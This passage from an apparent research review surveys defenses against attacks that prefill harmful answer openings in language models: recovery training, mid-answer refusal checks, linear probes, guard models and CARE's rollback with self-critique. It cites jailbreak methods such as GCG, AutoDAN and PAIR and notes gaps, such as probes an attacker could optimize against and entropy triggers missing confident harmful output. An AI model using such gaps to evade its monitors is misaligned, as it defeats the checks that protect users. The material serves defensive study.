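The model's score on a test of everyday requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also helped against attacks that did not supply any of the answer, although GCG still succeeded about a fifth of the time. Someone able to retrain the model on harmful examples could still undo much of its safety training.

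The supplied openings in this test were no longer than those in training. Zhang and colleagues tried much longer ones, using harmful answers from a model they had trained to misbehave. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma 2 9B model with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% for the original Gemma. Recovery training helped well beyond the lengths that Qi and colleagues used, but the model still often failed to refuse. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed cases where the model changed course without explicitly refusing.

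Other training methods may also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports on a method that trains in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, it suppressed the words of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaging 9.0 compared with 3.3 across three models. Models trained in stages also resisted better when the opening of an answer was supplied for them.

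Recovery training might also make uncertainty more useful. A model that has learned to break off partway through an answer should still assign some probability to refusing at that point, which could raise entropy or lower the compliance-refusal margin. Qi and colleagues found that their training increased the KL divergence from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers. This is consistent with such an effect, but KL divergence doesn't measure either signal. If the model became good enough at recovering, it would refuse by itself and the system would need the signal less.

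### Checking and rewriting an answer in progress

A model that doesn't recover by itself can often still judge its answer when the system interrupts it. Safety training teaches the model to refuse right after the formatting tokens that come before each answer. When Zhang and colleagues inserted these tokens again in the middle of harmful answers, many models refused.

Their simpler defense copies the conversation at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, adds the markers to the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens there. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the original answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate stayed above 95% even after 500 harmful tokens.

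A second version works without generating extra text. It feeds the hidden state at the inserted markers to a linear probe trained on harmful and harmless conversations. The probe was over 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations, clearly better than a probe at the last word of the answer. It detected nearly all harmful answers at every length up to 2,500 tokens, and cut the average success rate of attacks such as GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR from over 50% to below 3%.

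This is strong evidence that a system can detect harm after the model stops expressing doubt. But much of the evidence of harm is in the text itself. Granite Guardian, a separate IBM guard model that reads only the text, caught 95.6% to 99.6% of the 500-token answers. An attacker who knew about the probe could also optimize against it, which is a harder test than standard attacks or long harmful openings.

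Stopping an answer after a check doesn't take back what the user has already read. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by holding back the newest 40 tokens. A guard model checks the answer every 20 tokens. If it finds harm, the system deletes the 40 tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and has it write a short criticism of its own answer. This criticism replaces the deleted text, and the model continues from there. The system allows up to five attempts.

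Hu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 7B with BeaverTails, a set of prompts for measuring answer safety. The rate of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 4.53%. They also tested contrastive decoding, which lowers the scores of tokens favored by a model without safety training. Applying it to every token of every answer reduced the rate to 6.55%, but the responses almost never beat GPT-4o's in quality comparisons. When the system used it only after the guard model detected harm, the rate was 4.57% and the responses won 49.63% of the comparisons. With self-criticism, they won 55.95%.

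Users waited for 57 tokens on average, a modest delay. The system always holds back the first 40, and the other 17 correspond to about 43 rewrites per 100 answers. But if the guard model detects the harm only after more than 40 harmful tokens, the user has already seen some of them, and the harmful text that remains can still influence what the model generates next.

CARE uses a guard model to detect harmful output and does not use the generating model's uncertainty. Its rollback would work with any trigger, including a rise in entropy, but an entropy trigger would not stop a harmful answer that the model generates confidently.
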